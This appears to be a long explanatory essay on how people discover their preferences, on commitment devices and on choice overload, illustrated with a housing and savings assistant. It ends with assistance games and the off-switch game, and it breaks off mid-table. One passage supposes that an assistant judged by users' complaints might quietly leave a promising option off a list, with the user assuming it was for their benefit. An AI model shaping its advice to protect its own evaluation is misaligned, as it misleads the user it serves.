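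The model also shows why an assistant should not treat every choice as evidence of a taste. Suppose Alice takes the bus to work because she expects to start a new job within walking distance tomorrow. During the day she learns that she will be commuting for a few more weeks, so she takes Uber home. Her opinion of the two has not changed, but it is now useful to find out how much she likes Uber. An assistant that recorded the second ride as a preference for Uber would be wrong, because she was only trying it out. Cooke proves that such reversals can partly identify what a person is unsure about, even if nobody observes their choice of menus.

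Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, assume that people learn less from each experience than they do in Cooke's model. Their decision-maker finds out which of two goods they prefer only after consuming both, unless their ranking of other goods reveals it. In Cooke's model, a user can put a value on the suburb after a month there. In theirs, the user also needs a month in the centre, because they learn only which was better. If a user can say only "better than the last place", an assistant that books a single area has not given them a usable trial.

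In an example from Piermont and colleagues, a buyer is choosing between two laptops and between two phones. The buyer knows that if they prefer the PC to the Mac, they will also prefer an Android phone to an iPhone, but a preference for the Mac would leave the phones undecided. The buyer may therefore learn which phone they prefer just by trying the laptops. The paper also shows that an observer can identify the set of possible rankings from choices among menus of plans over time, without the lotteries that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini used.

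### Why learning can stop too early

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that people who learn their tastes by consuming may never discover all of them, even if they are fully rational. In an earlier version of the theory, Delaney and colleagues explain that they deliberately made learning easy. Their decision-maker has stable tastes, knows exactly how much she enjoyed each thing she tried, and never forgets. But she learns nothing from less than a minimum amount, which they call a nibble, just as an atom of apple would not tell anyone whether they like apples.

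Trying a little of something means giving up something else, and the possible gain is finite, so some goods are not worth trying. Given enough time, a person will try anything she expects to be better than her usual choice, but she may never try something that looks worse. People are less likely to learn whether they like a good if they are impatient, risk-averse, poor or short of time, or if the good is rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. A home, for example, is expensive, and a useful trial takes weeks.

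The user whose flat is worth 8 shows how a sensible decision can leave a lasting loss. They have a 40% chance of gaining 2 by moving to the suburb. That is an expected gain of 0.8, which is less than the 1 they would lose by trying it, so they are right to settle. But there is still a 40% chance that they are living in the wrong place, and they will have no reason to revisit the question unless something else changes.

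Mistaken beliefs make this worse when they are too pessimistic. If the true chance of liking the suburb is 0.4 but a user puts it at 0.25, their reservation value is 6, so they stay in a flat worth 7 when they ought to try the suburb, and they never find out whether they like it. If they put it at 0.8, their reservation value is 8.75, so they try the suburb and find out.

Other people's decisions can also keep someone from trying an option. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which limited people's exposure to rivals such as Netscape Navigator by pre-installing Internet Explorer with Windows in the 1990s.

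### An experiment with invented fruit

Delaney and colleagues tested these ideas in their experiment *Preference Discovery*, run on Mechanical Turk in February 2018. The 646 participants shopped for ten fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed true value between 50 and 80 points, drawn separately for each participant, and 1,000 points were worth a dollar. Participants began with a guess for each fruit, which could be off by up to 25 points in some versions and 49 in others. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value. In each round they could buy three or six units, depending on the version, from whichever fruits were available. Half of the fruits appeared in about one round in four, and the rest in about one in two. Bread, worth a known 65 points, was always on sale.

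| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every fruit that was truly better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Average efficiency over all rounds | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| Efficiency in the final round | 0.907 | 0.954 |
| Candidates for lasting loss | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Candidates for lasting loss, stricter definition | 12.7% | 12.4% |

Efficiency is the participant's earnings as a share of the most they could have earned in that round. The candidates for lasting loss had tried every fruit whose guess was higher than 65, but had missed at least one whose true value was higher than 65. They had no obvious reason to try more fruits, because every untried one looked worse than bread. The stricter definition counts only people who had also tried every fruit that a very far-sighted shopper might have thought worth testing. Doubling the number of rounds did not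 significantly change the share of participants who met each definition.

These efficiencies look high partly because bread was a good default. Given the range of values and how often the fruits appeared, someone who bought only bread would have averaged roughly 0.88. The 10-round group did worse, in part because they earned nothing in about 7% of rounds, presumably when they ran out of time. By round 20, participants had closed more than half of the gap between buying only bread and choosing perfectly. Some of the remaining loss was error, since in 21% of choices people bought one item they had tried when a better one they had also tried was available.

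Beliefs about untried fruit became pessimistic, as the theory predicts. The guesses were right on average at the start, but by round 20 the guesses for fruits that participants had still not tried were about 15 points too low. This happened because participants bought the fruits whose guesses were too high and learned the truth about them, which left the fruits whose guesses were too low. No individual guess fell. However, the experiment treats the displayed guess as the participant's belief, and a careful participant may have realised that a very low guess was probably wrong. Even so, an assistant that asks users how much they would like places they have avoided should expect the answers to be too low on average.

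Participants did not plan far ahead. Those with 20 rounds had more to gain from early trials than those with 10, but they tried fewer of the available goods in the first round. By round 10, however, they had tried more. People with larger budgets were more likely to try everything (36% compared with 27%), which fits the theory.

Delaney and colleagues assigned the values so that everyone had the same amount to learn and every loss could be measured exactly. This method, which economists call induced values, cannot show whether people have stable tastes for real goods, because the experiment supplies the tastes. It also cannot show how well people recognise what they like. Participants saw a fruit's true value after one purchase, whereas a tenant trying out the suburb for a month has to judge it through bad weather and a new job. Participants also could not tire of a fruit or come to like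 it more. The experiment is good evidence about when people stop trying things, and Delaney and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for houses and jobs, where each trial is a large commitment.

### An experiment with music

In *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026), participants chose one of four musical styles in each of 50 rounds, listened to a one-minute sample and rated it on a 10-point scale. Of the participants, 68 chose among familiar styles (pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues), and the other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. Everyone took home a recording of ten pieces chosen according to their ratings, which gave them a reason to rate honestly.

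Both groups explored most in the first 12 rounds. The researchers measured how concentrated each person's choices were by summing the squared shares of the four styles, which gives 0.25 for an even split and 1 for a single style. In the familiar group, the average rose from 0.42 in rounds 1–12 to 0.54 in rounds 13–25, then stayed about the same. In the unfamiliar group, it rose from 0.29 to 0.37 and stayed there. According to the researchers' model of learning, people passed over the style they could expect to enjoy most in 44.7% of choices in the familiar group and 61.5% in the unfamiliar one.

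Even people who knew the styles had something to learn. They liked classical music and jazz more than their earlier listening habits suggested, and pop and rock less. By the model's estimate, the average error in people's expectations fell over the experiment from 1.88 rating points to 0.50 for pop and rock, and from 2.28 to 0.43 for African music. The errors shrank for every style, but some error remained in each.

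In the familiar group, people who spread their early choices widely gave higher ratings overall than those who did not (5.68 against 5.43), but in the unfamiliar group both averaged 4.87. The early explorers there spent more time on music they disliked, while the others grew tired of their favourites. However, people chose how much to explore, and those who scored high on openness, a personality trait, explored several times as much as those who scored low. The comparison therefore cannot show how exploring would affect a user who is not inclined to it.

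The researchers interpret many of the scattered choices as random exploration, but a liking for variety would produce a similar pattern. The categories may also have been too vague to learn about, since outside judges matched the unfamiliar pieces to the right region only 52–61% of the time, compared with at least 88% for the familiar styles. A user who tries "the suburb" has the same problem if its streets differ greatly. And because the model assumes that each person has a stable taste for each style, it cannot show whether listeners discovered their liking for African music or formed it in the laboratory.

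### Stable choices as evidence

In both experiments, people's choices settled before they had finished learning. Among the fruit shoppers with 20 rounds, 86% tried nothing new in the last three, yet 42% had left at least one fruit untried that was better than bread. The music listeners' choices were no more concentrated in the second half than in rounds 13–25, although their expectations were still wrong at the end.

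An assistant therefore can't conclude that a user has discovered what they prefer just because they renew the same lease every year. The user whose flat is worth 8 has never lived in the suburb, so they will renew whether or not they would prefer it. After ten renewals, the chance that they would prefer it is still 0.4.

The assistant can learn more by considering what the user tried before settling. Someone who has lived in both the suburb and the centre and keeps renewing their lease in the centre has compared the two, but if they have only ever lived in the centre, the assistant can infer little about how much they would like the suburb. Changing choices are also ambiguous, since a user who alternates between two cafés may know exactly how much they like each and just want a change from yesterday's.

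A user who was right to settle may later have good reason to start exploring again. If the cost of a trial falls from 1 to 0.4, perhaps because a friend in the suburb offers a spare room, the suburb's reservation value rises from 7.5 to 9. The user with a flat worth 8 should then try the suburb, even though neither their taste nor their opinion of it has changed.

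## When fewer options serve a person better

Some users looking for a home may be better off with fewer options. If an assistant finds one more flat, some would take it and regret it, or wear themselves out resisting it. Others enjoy a home less while they can still swap it for another. Kreps's monotonicity axiom assumes that an extra option does no harm, which is true for users who can ignore it. Users who would benefit from a shorter menu do not always know it, and some who ask for one choose a bad one.

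### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give the example of a diner who wants a vegetarian lunch when they think about it in the morning but knows they will crave a hamburger by noon. The diner can book a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and resist the hamburger with some effort. To describe such people, Gul and Pesendorfer use an axiom called set betweenness:

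if *A* ≿ *B*, then *A* ≿ *A* ∪ *B* ≿ *B*

A combined menu is never better than the better of its two parts, nor worse than the worse one. Together with consistency, continuity and the independence axiom for lotteries, this holds exactly when the person ranks menus by

*U*(*A*) = max<sub>*x* ∈ *A*</sub> [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max<sub>*y* ∈ *A*</sub> *v*(*y*)

Here *u* is how good an option is for the person when they consider it calmly, and *v* is how strongly it tempts them when they choose. They take the option with the highest *u* + *v*. If another available option has a higher *v* than the one they take, the difference in *v* is the effort of resisting it.

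Suppose a user who is trying to save has three flats to choose from.

| | Calm value *u* | Pull *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Modest flat | 10 | 0 |
| Flat with a balcony | 10 | 3 |
| Penthouse | 2 | 6 |

The modest flat alone is worth 10 and the penthouse alone is worth 2. If both are available and the penthouse has a pull of 6, the user still takes the modest flat, because 10 is more than 2 + 6. But resisting the penthouse lowers the menu's value by 6, to 4. If the pull were 9, the user would give in and end up with 2. Either way, adding the penthouse to the modest flat makes the menu worse, which breaks monotonicity.

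Temptation can also break Kreps's other axiom, redundancy, under which an option that adds no value to a menu still adds none when other options are added to that menu. Adding the balcony flat to a menu with only the modest flat leaves the menu's value at 10. But if the penthouse is also available, adding the balcony flat raises the value from 4 to 7, because the balcony flat is as sensible as the modest flat and easier to choose over the penthouse. So an assistant that cannot remove a temptation may still help by finding a sensible option that is more appealing.

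Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that some forms of temptation do not fit their axiom, set betweenness. For example, someone who can turn down one penthouse but not three in an afternoon might prefer either of two short lists to both combined. *Temptation Driven Preferences* argues that the axiom excludes plausible cases that may matter in practice. It proposes two other axioms, including desire for commitment, which requires that, for any menu, the person would rather commit to some item on it than keep the whole menu.

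That describes someone who already knows what they want and fears they won't do it. The user who is unsure about the centre and the suburb would rather keep both areas open than commit to either, which violates both this test and set betweenness. Modelling a person who is both tempted and unsure requires elements of each theory.

### Tempted and unsure at once

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, combine the two in a model of saving. A person divides a sum *y* between spending now, *c*, and savings for later, *k*. Their need for money now depends on a taste state θ, which they will learn only when the time comes. In advance, they want to maximise the average of

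θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)

When they actually choose, they maximise

θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

where β is below 1. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation to spend. Both versions of the person agree that a higher θ justifies more spending, but the later one always wants somewhat more than the earlier one would allow.

The earlier self can remove some of the combinations of spending and saving but cannot make the later choice, because only the later self will know θ. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party sets the terms and a better-informed party with different aims acts under them. The best menu has to leave the later self enough room to use what they know, but not so much that they overspend.

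Suppose a user has 100 left each month after rent. Let *U* and *W* be logarithms, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and let θ be 0.5 in an ordinary month and 1.5 in an expensive one. Both kinds of month are equally likely. When calm, the user plans to spend 33 in an ordinary month and 60 in an expensive one.

| β | Spending without limits (ordinary, expensive) | Best menu of spending levels |
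|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 60 | No limits |
| 0.6 | 45, 71 | 33 or 60 |
| 0.5 | 50, 75 | 37.5 or 62.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.5, 83 | 50 only |

At β = 0.6, removing every level of spending except 33 and 60 is enough. In an ordinary month, 60 is more than even the tempted user wants, so they settle for 33. At β = 0.5, they would take the 60 in an ordinary month too. The best menu then raises both levels until the higher one leaves too little savings to be attractive when the money isn't really needed. At β = 0.3, distinguishing between the months is no longer worthwhile, and the user is best served by committing to one amount. Amador and colleagues prove that, with two taste states, a single amount is best whenever β is at or below the ratio of the lower θ to the higher one, which is one third here.

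If θ can take any value in a range, the best menu always includes a minimum savings rule, at least for the highest values. This is because a tempted person with need θ has exactly the same preferences as an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. When θ is 1.1, the user behaves as if it were 1.375, which could be a real need. When θ is 1.3, they behave as if it were 1.625, which is more than they ever need. So letting the user spend more as θ rises above 1.2 gains nothing.

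The best limit takes effect somewhat earlier, at the value θ<sub>p</sub> that solves

θ<sub>p</sub>/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θ<sub>p</sub>]

Here θ<sub>p</sub> is 1.0, because 1.0/0.8 = 1.25, which is the average of θ between 1.0 and 1.5. The user can spend at most about 56, the amount they would have planned for a need of 1.25, so they must save at least 44. Below θ = 1.0 they can spend as they like, even though they will overspend a little. At θ = 0.8, for example, they spend 50 instead of the 44 they had planned. A stronger temptation lowers θ<sub>p</sub> and raises the minimum they must save.

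A minimum savings rule is the whole of the best menu only if the probability density *f* of the taste states does not fall too steeply. For every θ up to θ<sub>p</sub>, it must satisfy

θ*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

With β = 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so only a very steep fall in the density would violate the condition. A uniform density always satisfies it. If the condition fails, the person can do better by also removing some intermediate levels of spending. People who wanted one of those levels must move up or down, and where the density falls steeply, more of them are near the lower end and move down. The table above is an extreme example, since all the probability lies on two values. In some cases, including options that waste money may even help, because spending more then carries a cost. If there is no upper bound on what the person might need, the argument for a limit can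 fail, and full flexibility may be best.

### What an assistant can observe

The trade-off exists only because θ, the person's taste state, is private. Amador and colleagues note that if an outside party could observe and verify θ, a contract could set spending for each taste state in advance. The person would then get exactly what they had planned, with no temptation.

An assistant that sees a user's calendar and bills may know part of θ. Suppose it can tell only whether the month's need is above or below 1.0. In expensive months, when the need is above 1.0, the best limit is still 56. In ordinary months, applying the same formula to the range from 0.5 to 1.0 gives θ<sub>p</sub> = 0.67 and a limit of about 45. The assistant can therefore tighten the limit in ordinary months without restricting the user further in expensive ones. In expensive months, a tempted user always wants to spend at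 least 56, so the limit amounts to a fixed sum. In ordinary months, the user still needs some freedom below 45 because the assistant does not know the exact θ.

A limit that allows exceptions works only if they require evidence that a tempted user can't easily produce. A dentist's invoice would do, but a message saying "this month is different" would not, because the user would have the same reason to send it whether or not it was true. The user must also be unable to cancel the limit just by telling the assistant to ignore it, since otherwise they would still have all the same options.

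An assistant cannot solve the problem by looking at past spending either. A tempted user with need θ behaves like an untempted one with need θ/β, so an assistant that treats every purchase as evidence of what the user values will mistake temptation for need. It could tell the two apart only with other information, such as a spending plan the user made before the month began.

### Commitments that people choose badly

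The people discussed so far knew how strong their own temptation was, but a field experiment in the Philippines suggests that many people do not (John 2018, *When Commitment Fails*). The experiment began with 913 people who managed their household's budget and had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. A week later, a bank's marketers visited most of them, helped them write a savings plan and offered them a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos.

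A randomly chosen half could then turn the plan into a binding contract. Those who did had to make weekly or fortnightly deposits, and if they fell three behind, the bank closed the account and gave a penalty to charity. They set the penalty themselves, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos. Another quarter could lock up their savings until they reached a chosen date or amount, without having to keep depositing. The rest were the control group.

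| | Instalment contract | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Extra bank savings, averaged over everyone in the group | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Clients who defaulted | 55% | – |
| Clients who made no deposit after the first | 31% | 79% |

Of the 114 people who took the instalment contract, 63 defaulted, even though the contract looks very successful on average compared with the control group's mean savings of 27 pesos. Of those who defaulted, 31 lost everything they had deposited. The penalties came to about a day's wage.

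Bad luck explains some of this, since people who had suffered more emergencies were more likely to default. But the emergency rate was only about 3% a week, and 35 clients stopped right after their opening deposit. John's preferred explanation is that clients recognised their temptation but underestimated it. Suppose saving will cost someone 50 and bring an expected benefit of 95 later. If their β is 0.4, they will value that benefit at 38 when it is time to save, so they need a penalty of at least 12 to go through with it. If they believe their β is 0.5, they expect to value it at 47.5 and choose a penalty of 2.5. In this model, they then fail to save and also pay the penalty, so a commitment that is slightly too weak leaves them worse off than none.

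A person who knows their β (how strongly they favour the present) either sets a high enough penalty or declines the contract if such a penalty would be too risky in an emergency. Two findings are consistent with some clients misjudging their β. About 80% chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed, and people whose answers about money showed a bias towards the present, but who said they felt little temptation, were more likely to sign up and then default. But these measures are rough, and women with little say over the household budget also defaulted more often (94% of participants were women). Some clients may have discovered that a weekly deposit caused arguments at home.

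John later offered clients the contract again to estimate how many had made a mistake. Among those who had defaulted, 71% declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed their plan. Some of the successful clients may have had nothing more to save for, so not every refusal is a sign of regret.

The experiment is not evidence against commitment in general. The 51 clients who completed their plans could have compensated all the others for their penalties if each valued success at 223 pesos or more, about 8% of their average goal. In an earlier study of smokers that John describes, 66% of those who staked their savings on quitting failed the test and lost the money, but offering smokers this option still raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points. John found that follow-through in such studies was often well below 50%. The notable exception was an experiment with data-entry workers,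 who met their targets 97% of the time. They had chosen modest targets, and the researchers had set high stakes.

### Enjoying a choice less because it can change

A person may also be better off with fewer options when nothing tempts them. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught 64 Harvard students to print two of their own photographs, then asked each to give one up. Some could exchange the prints within a few days, and the others could not change their choice. About half of the students reported how much they liked the print they had kept, and the rest predicted how much they would like it.

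The students who made predictions expected that being able to exchange prints would make no difference. But among those who reported their actual feelings, the preference for the print they had kept grew more when the choice was final (*p* = .03). Only one student asked to exchange. About a week later, when nobody could exchange any longer, the difference remained but was only marginally significant (*p* = .06).

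Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in a second study, 60 students chose between two art posters before learning whether they could change their minds. Those who learned that their choice was final moved their poster up by an average of 0.71 places in a ranking of nine, while those with a month to exchange it moved it down by 0.07. Gilbert and Ebert believe that people make the best of what they can't change, but keep looking for faults in what they might still return. They then described the poster study to 89 other students, and 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange posters.

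This last result is a problem for an assistant that learns from choices, because giving people the menu they prefer may leave them less content. The assistant will see nothing wrong in their ranking of menus, since people who prefer the exchangeable poster satisfy monotonicity, and that axiom describes what they choose but not how satisfied they will be.

The samples were small, with only 29 students reporting on their actual posters, and the main results were close to the usual significance threshold. Direct replications are hard to find, but later experiments have reported similar effects. In *Keeping one's options open*, people who could still revise a decision had less working memory available and felt more regret. Three studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggest that such people think more about the faults of what they chose and the merits of what they turned down. A review, *Second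 Thoughts About Decision Reversibility: An Empirical Overview*, calls the evidence for lower satisfaction unequivocal.

Whether a final choice makes someone happier may depend on the person. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, the researcher Shiner proposed that people who always search for the best possible option are more comfortable with reversible decisions than people who settle for a good one. A commentary published by SBS reports that newer research hints at such a difference. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that every user would be happier with a final choice.

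Whether fewer options help also depends on the stakes and on how much the person still has to learn. The students liked their options about equally and had little more to learn about them. Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change may well help when people know little about their options and could make a dreadful mistake, as with jobs, marriages and places to live. In the housing example, being able to leave for a fee of 2 adds 1.6 to the value of a lease in the centre, so a binding lease is better only if the nagging thought of leaving would reduce the user's enjoyment by more than 1.6. If the user already knows that they want the centre and is choosing between two similar flats there, flexibility gains them little, and even a small loss of enjoyment would be a reason to make the choice final.

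### Paying for options, and having too many

People sometimes give up money to keep options of little use to them. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely reported this in 2004 from a computer game in which players opened doors and earned money in the rooms behind them. When doors would disappear if neglected, players spent effort and money to keep them open, even if the rooms were of little interest. Experience and clear information about the payoffs did not stop this. Shin and Ariely thought the players disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility.

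Players who keep a useless room available do not break monotonicity, but an observer who applies Kreps's theorem to them would wrongly infer a taste state in which that room is best. A user who says "don't let that flat go" the day before a listing expires may be reacting in the same way. The assistant can check by asking whether they would want to hear about the flat if it were newly listed.

Having many options can be a burden even when none of them is about to disappear. In Science Norway, the researcher Kirkebøen says people tend to be more satisfied with a bottle of wine chosen from three than with the same bottle chosen from a hundred, because they have turned down fewer alternatives. The best-known evidence is a jam experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. A large display attracted more shoppers than a small one, but fewer of them bought anything.

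Later studies had mixed results. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the available experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, but results varied a lot, and in some studies people did better with more choice. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman concluded that the effect does appear under certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people are unsure of their preferences. If they are right, a wide range of options is most likely to overwhelm the users who most need it to discover their tastes.

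Even if the assistant shows only a few options and keeps the rest in reserve, how it shows them matters. In *Eternal Quest for the Best*, Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013) found in laboratory and field experiments that people who saw options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice, and less committed to it, than people who saw them all together. People seeing one option at a time could always imagine a better one coming next, instead of comparing the options with one another as the other group did. An assistant that sends one listing a day may have the same effect.

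### Regret and scrutiny

An option that a person turns down can also hurt them later, if it turns out to have been the best one. Todd Sarver modelled this kind of regret in 2008, and Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, extend the idea to people who learn something before they choose. In their model, the person compares the result with the best they could have had from the menu, or expects someone else to make that comparison. They lose *K* times the difference. A menu is then worth

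*V*(*A*) = (1 + *K*) × (expected value of the person's choice) − *K* × (expected value of the best choice in hindsight)

If we treat the user's taste as the thing they discover afterwards, we can apply this to the housing example. A menu with only the centre is worth 7.6 at any *K*, since there is no alternative to regret. With the suburb added, the value depends on how much the user learns before signing:

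- if they learn nothing: 7.6 − 2.4*K*
- if they form an impression that is right 80% of the time: 8.8 − 1.2*K*
- if they learn their taste completely: 10

A user who will learn nothing is therefore better off without the suburb at any *K* above zero. One who forms the impression is better off keeping it only if *K* is below 1. This breaks monotonicity, as temptation does, but here the user still picks the best option given what they know and suffers only from the comparison. An assistant can therefore reduce the harm by helping the user learn more before they sign, as well as by shortening the list.

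Cheung and Wang replace monotonicity with a weaker axiom, conservatism, under which adding an option never makes a menu worse if, whatever the person discovers, something already on the menu would be at least as good. Suppose a flat on the edge of the centre is worth 8 to the user whichever area they turn out to prefer. If both areas are already on the menu, this flat is never the best choice in hindsight, so adding it gives the user nothing new to regret. For a user who will learn nothing, it raises the menu's value from 7.6 − 2.4*K* to 8 − 2*K*. Redundancy can fail here too, because at *K* = 1/3 the edge flat adds nothing to a menu with only the centre but adds 0.53 to a menu with both areas.

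Fear of being judged in hindsight can also distort what one person offers another. In one of Cheung and Wang's examples, a physician can offer an experimental treatment in addition to two established ones. Including it raises the patient's expected outcome from 6 to 6.5, but also makes the physician look worse whenever a treatment they did not choose would have worked best. If *K* is above 1/3, the physician leaves it out, even though both want the same outcome. An assistant whose developers judge it by users' complaints could have a similar reason to leave a promising but risky flat off a list. The user would see a shorter list and assume it was for their benefit.

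### Telling a wish for commitment from a mistake

When a user says, "Just sign something so I can stop looking," the assistant has to work out which of these problems they have. It can ask whether they would mind if the other flats remained available but it stopped showing them. A user who is only tired of listings will be happy with that and doesn't need a binding lease. But that won't be enough for someone who expects to go looking for the penthouse at midnight, because they want the option gone.

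The timing of a request also matters, because one made before the temptation arises is more likely to reflect calm judgement than one made in the middle of it. John used this idea in the experiment by having clients sign the contract a week before they had to pay the opening deposit. If a user asks for a lasting restriction the night after an expensive mistake, the assistant might likewise ask them to confirm it a few days later.

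A user who calmly and sincerely wants a commitment contract can still choose a bad one, because they may misjudge how strong the commitment needs to be. To test this, the assistant could first run the savings plan for three or four weeks without a penalty. If the user makes every deposit, they may not need a commitment. If they miss most of them, a small penalty is unlikely to be enough, and the assistant should say so. In John's experiment, most of the people who defaulted made at most one deposit after opening the account, so a short test could have warned many of them before they risked a penalty.

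The assistant must also distinguish temptation from a taste the user has yet to discover. Someone who keeps opening listings in the suburb after choosing the centre may be failing to stick to a decision, or may have good reason to doubt it. If they have never lived in either area, they may still learn which they prefer, and a binding lease would prevent them from acting on that. If they have lived in both and repeat the same search whenever they feel restless, commitment is more likely to help.

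### The objection from paternalism

An assistant that removes options for a user's own good can be accused of paternalism. The theory makes this accusation more serious because its mathematics is the same whoever wants the restriction. Amador and colleagues apply their model unchanged to a parent who wants a child to study more than the child does. The child maximises θ*U*(leisure) + β*W*(schooling), the parent leaves out the β, and minimum schooling replaces minimum savings. An assistant could take the parent's role and attribute any purchase it disapproved of to a low β. The user's spending could not disprove this, since a genuine need would produce the same behaviour.

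Commitment is usually defended against the charge of paternalism on the grounds that the person asked for it. In the savings model, the user's earlier self imposes the restriction and the assistant only carries it out. This defense assumes that the earlier self has the right to decide. In Robert Strotz's older theory, the earlier and later selves have different preferences, so removing an option that the later self wants never makes the person clearly better off. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that the person's preferences need not change. A diner who dislikes having to resist a hamburger is better off without that option by their own unchanged standards.

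The right description depends on the user, and the assistant can ask. A user who says "I know I'll regret this" when tempted still agrees with their earlier self. A user who says they no longer care about saving may have a new preference, and the assistant has no good reason to hold them to the old one.

Consent does not settle whether a commitment serves someone, since John's clients consented and many still lost money. In John's model, a higher minimum penalty can help people who underestimate their temptation, either by making the commitment strong enough to work or by deterring them from making it. But it harms people who judge themselves correctly and would have succeeded with a smaller penalty, and a minimum that is still too low only makes failure more expensive. Imposing a minimum on everyone would therefore help some users at the expense of others. An assistant that knows a user's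 record can do better by telling them how likely the plan is to fail and letting them decide.

The assistant and the user should also agree in advance on which events end the commitment. An outside party can verify such events, so the user can get out for a genuine need but not because of temptation. Clients with John's accounts, for example, could close them without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a move out of the area or a natural disaster, and none did in the six months of the study.

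## Assistance games: deferring to a person who knows what they want

A savings limit works only if the user can't cancel it at will. In most other decisions the user makes the final choice, and an assistant that is unsure what they want can defer to them. Assistance games measure the value of deferring, but they assume that the user already knows their own preferences. When that assumption is false, deferring can be worth less than acting on the assistant's own guess.

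### What each player can see

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a person and an assistant with these parts:

- a set of world states *s*, which both players see
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible parameters θ, which describe what the person might want
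- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>; θ), which both players receive
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

The game begins with a random draw of θ, which only the person observes and which stays the same throughout. In each round, both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. They try to maximise the discounted total.

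In the housing example, θ is the user's preference for the centre or the suburb, and the starting distribution gives the centre a probability of 0.6. The assistant learns about θ from what the user says, visits and turns down.

Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied assistants that infer a person's hidden goal, but their model treated the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person is also a player and can choose an action partly to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

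Suppose θ is 0.51. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips may infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. A user who only slightly prefers the centre should likewise tell the assistant how slight the preference is.

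Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a single planner could solve the game with a plan that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The housing assistant could forget every message and viewing as long as it remembered the probability it had inferred from them. This works because θ is the only thing the person knows and the assistant doesn't. If a user is still finding out what they like, the assistant would also have to track their changing opinion of each area.

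### The value of deferring

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a single decision by a robot, which can take an action worth *U* to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot knows only how likely each value of *U* is, but the person knows *U* itself, so they allow the action if it would help them and otherwise press the off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) emphasise that the game covers any decision an agent could leave to a person. For example, a user who answers a proposed booking with "No, leave it" is making the same choice as a person who presses the off switch.

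Suppose the housing assistant finds a flat above a row of bars. Compared with the flat the user would otherwise rent, it is worth 3 more to someone who likes a lively street and 3 less to someone who doesn't. The assistant puts the chance that this user likes lively streets at 0.6. Its three moves are worth:

- take the flat: E[*U*] = 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6
- leave it: 0
- defer to the user: E[max(*U*, 0)] = 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

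The gain from deferring is the difference between the last value and the better of the other two:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) = 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2

When the user knows *U*, the expected gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

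The gain from deferring also has the form of quasi-option value, which is the average value of the best option in each case minus the value of the single option that is best on average. Because the user already has the facts, the assistant can get the same kind of gain without waiting, by letting the user choose. In the original housing decision, deferring gains 2.4, the same as asking a question of a user who knows their taste.

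Deferring helps less as the assistant becomes more certain. If it thinks there is a 0.95 chance that the user would like the flat above the bars, deferring adds only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so asking is not worthwhile if the interruption leaves the user 0.2 worse off. But if the assistant is overconfident and the true chance is 0.6, taking the flat without asking has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for asking. Asking unnecessarily is a smaller mistake, losing only 0.05 each time when the user is 95% likely to say yes.

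Those small losses add up, so designers can't make an assistant safe just by making it doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies defers more readily but produces less value. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the user may be wrong

Now suppose the user misjudges their own taste with probability *e*. They accept a flat they would like with probability 1 − *e* and one they would dislike with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

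0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 3 − 0.4 × *e* × 3 = 1.8 − 3*e*

| Chance that the user misjudges their taste | Defer | Take the flat |
|---|---|---|
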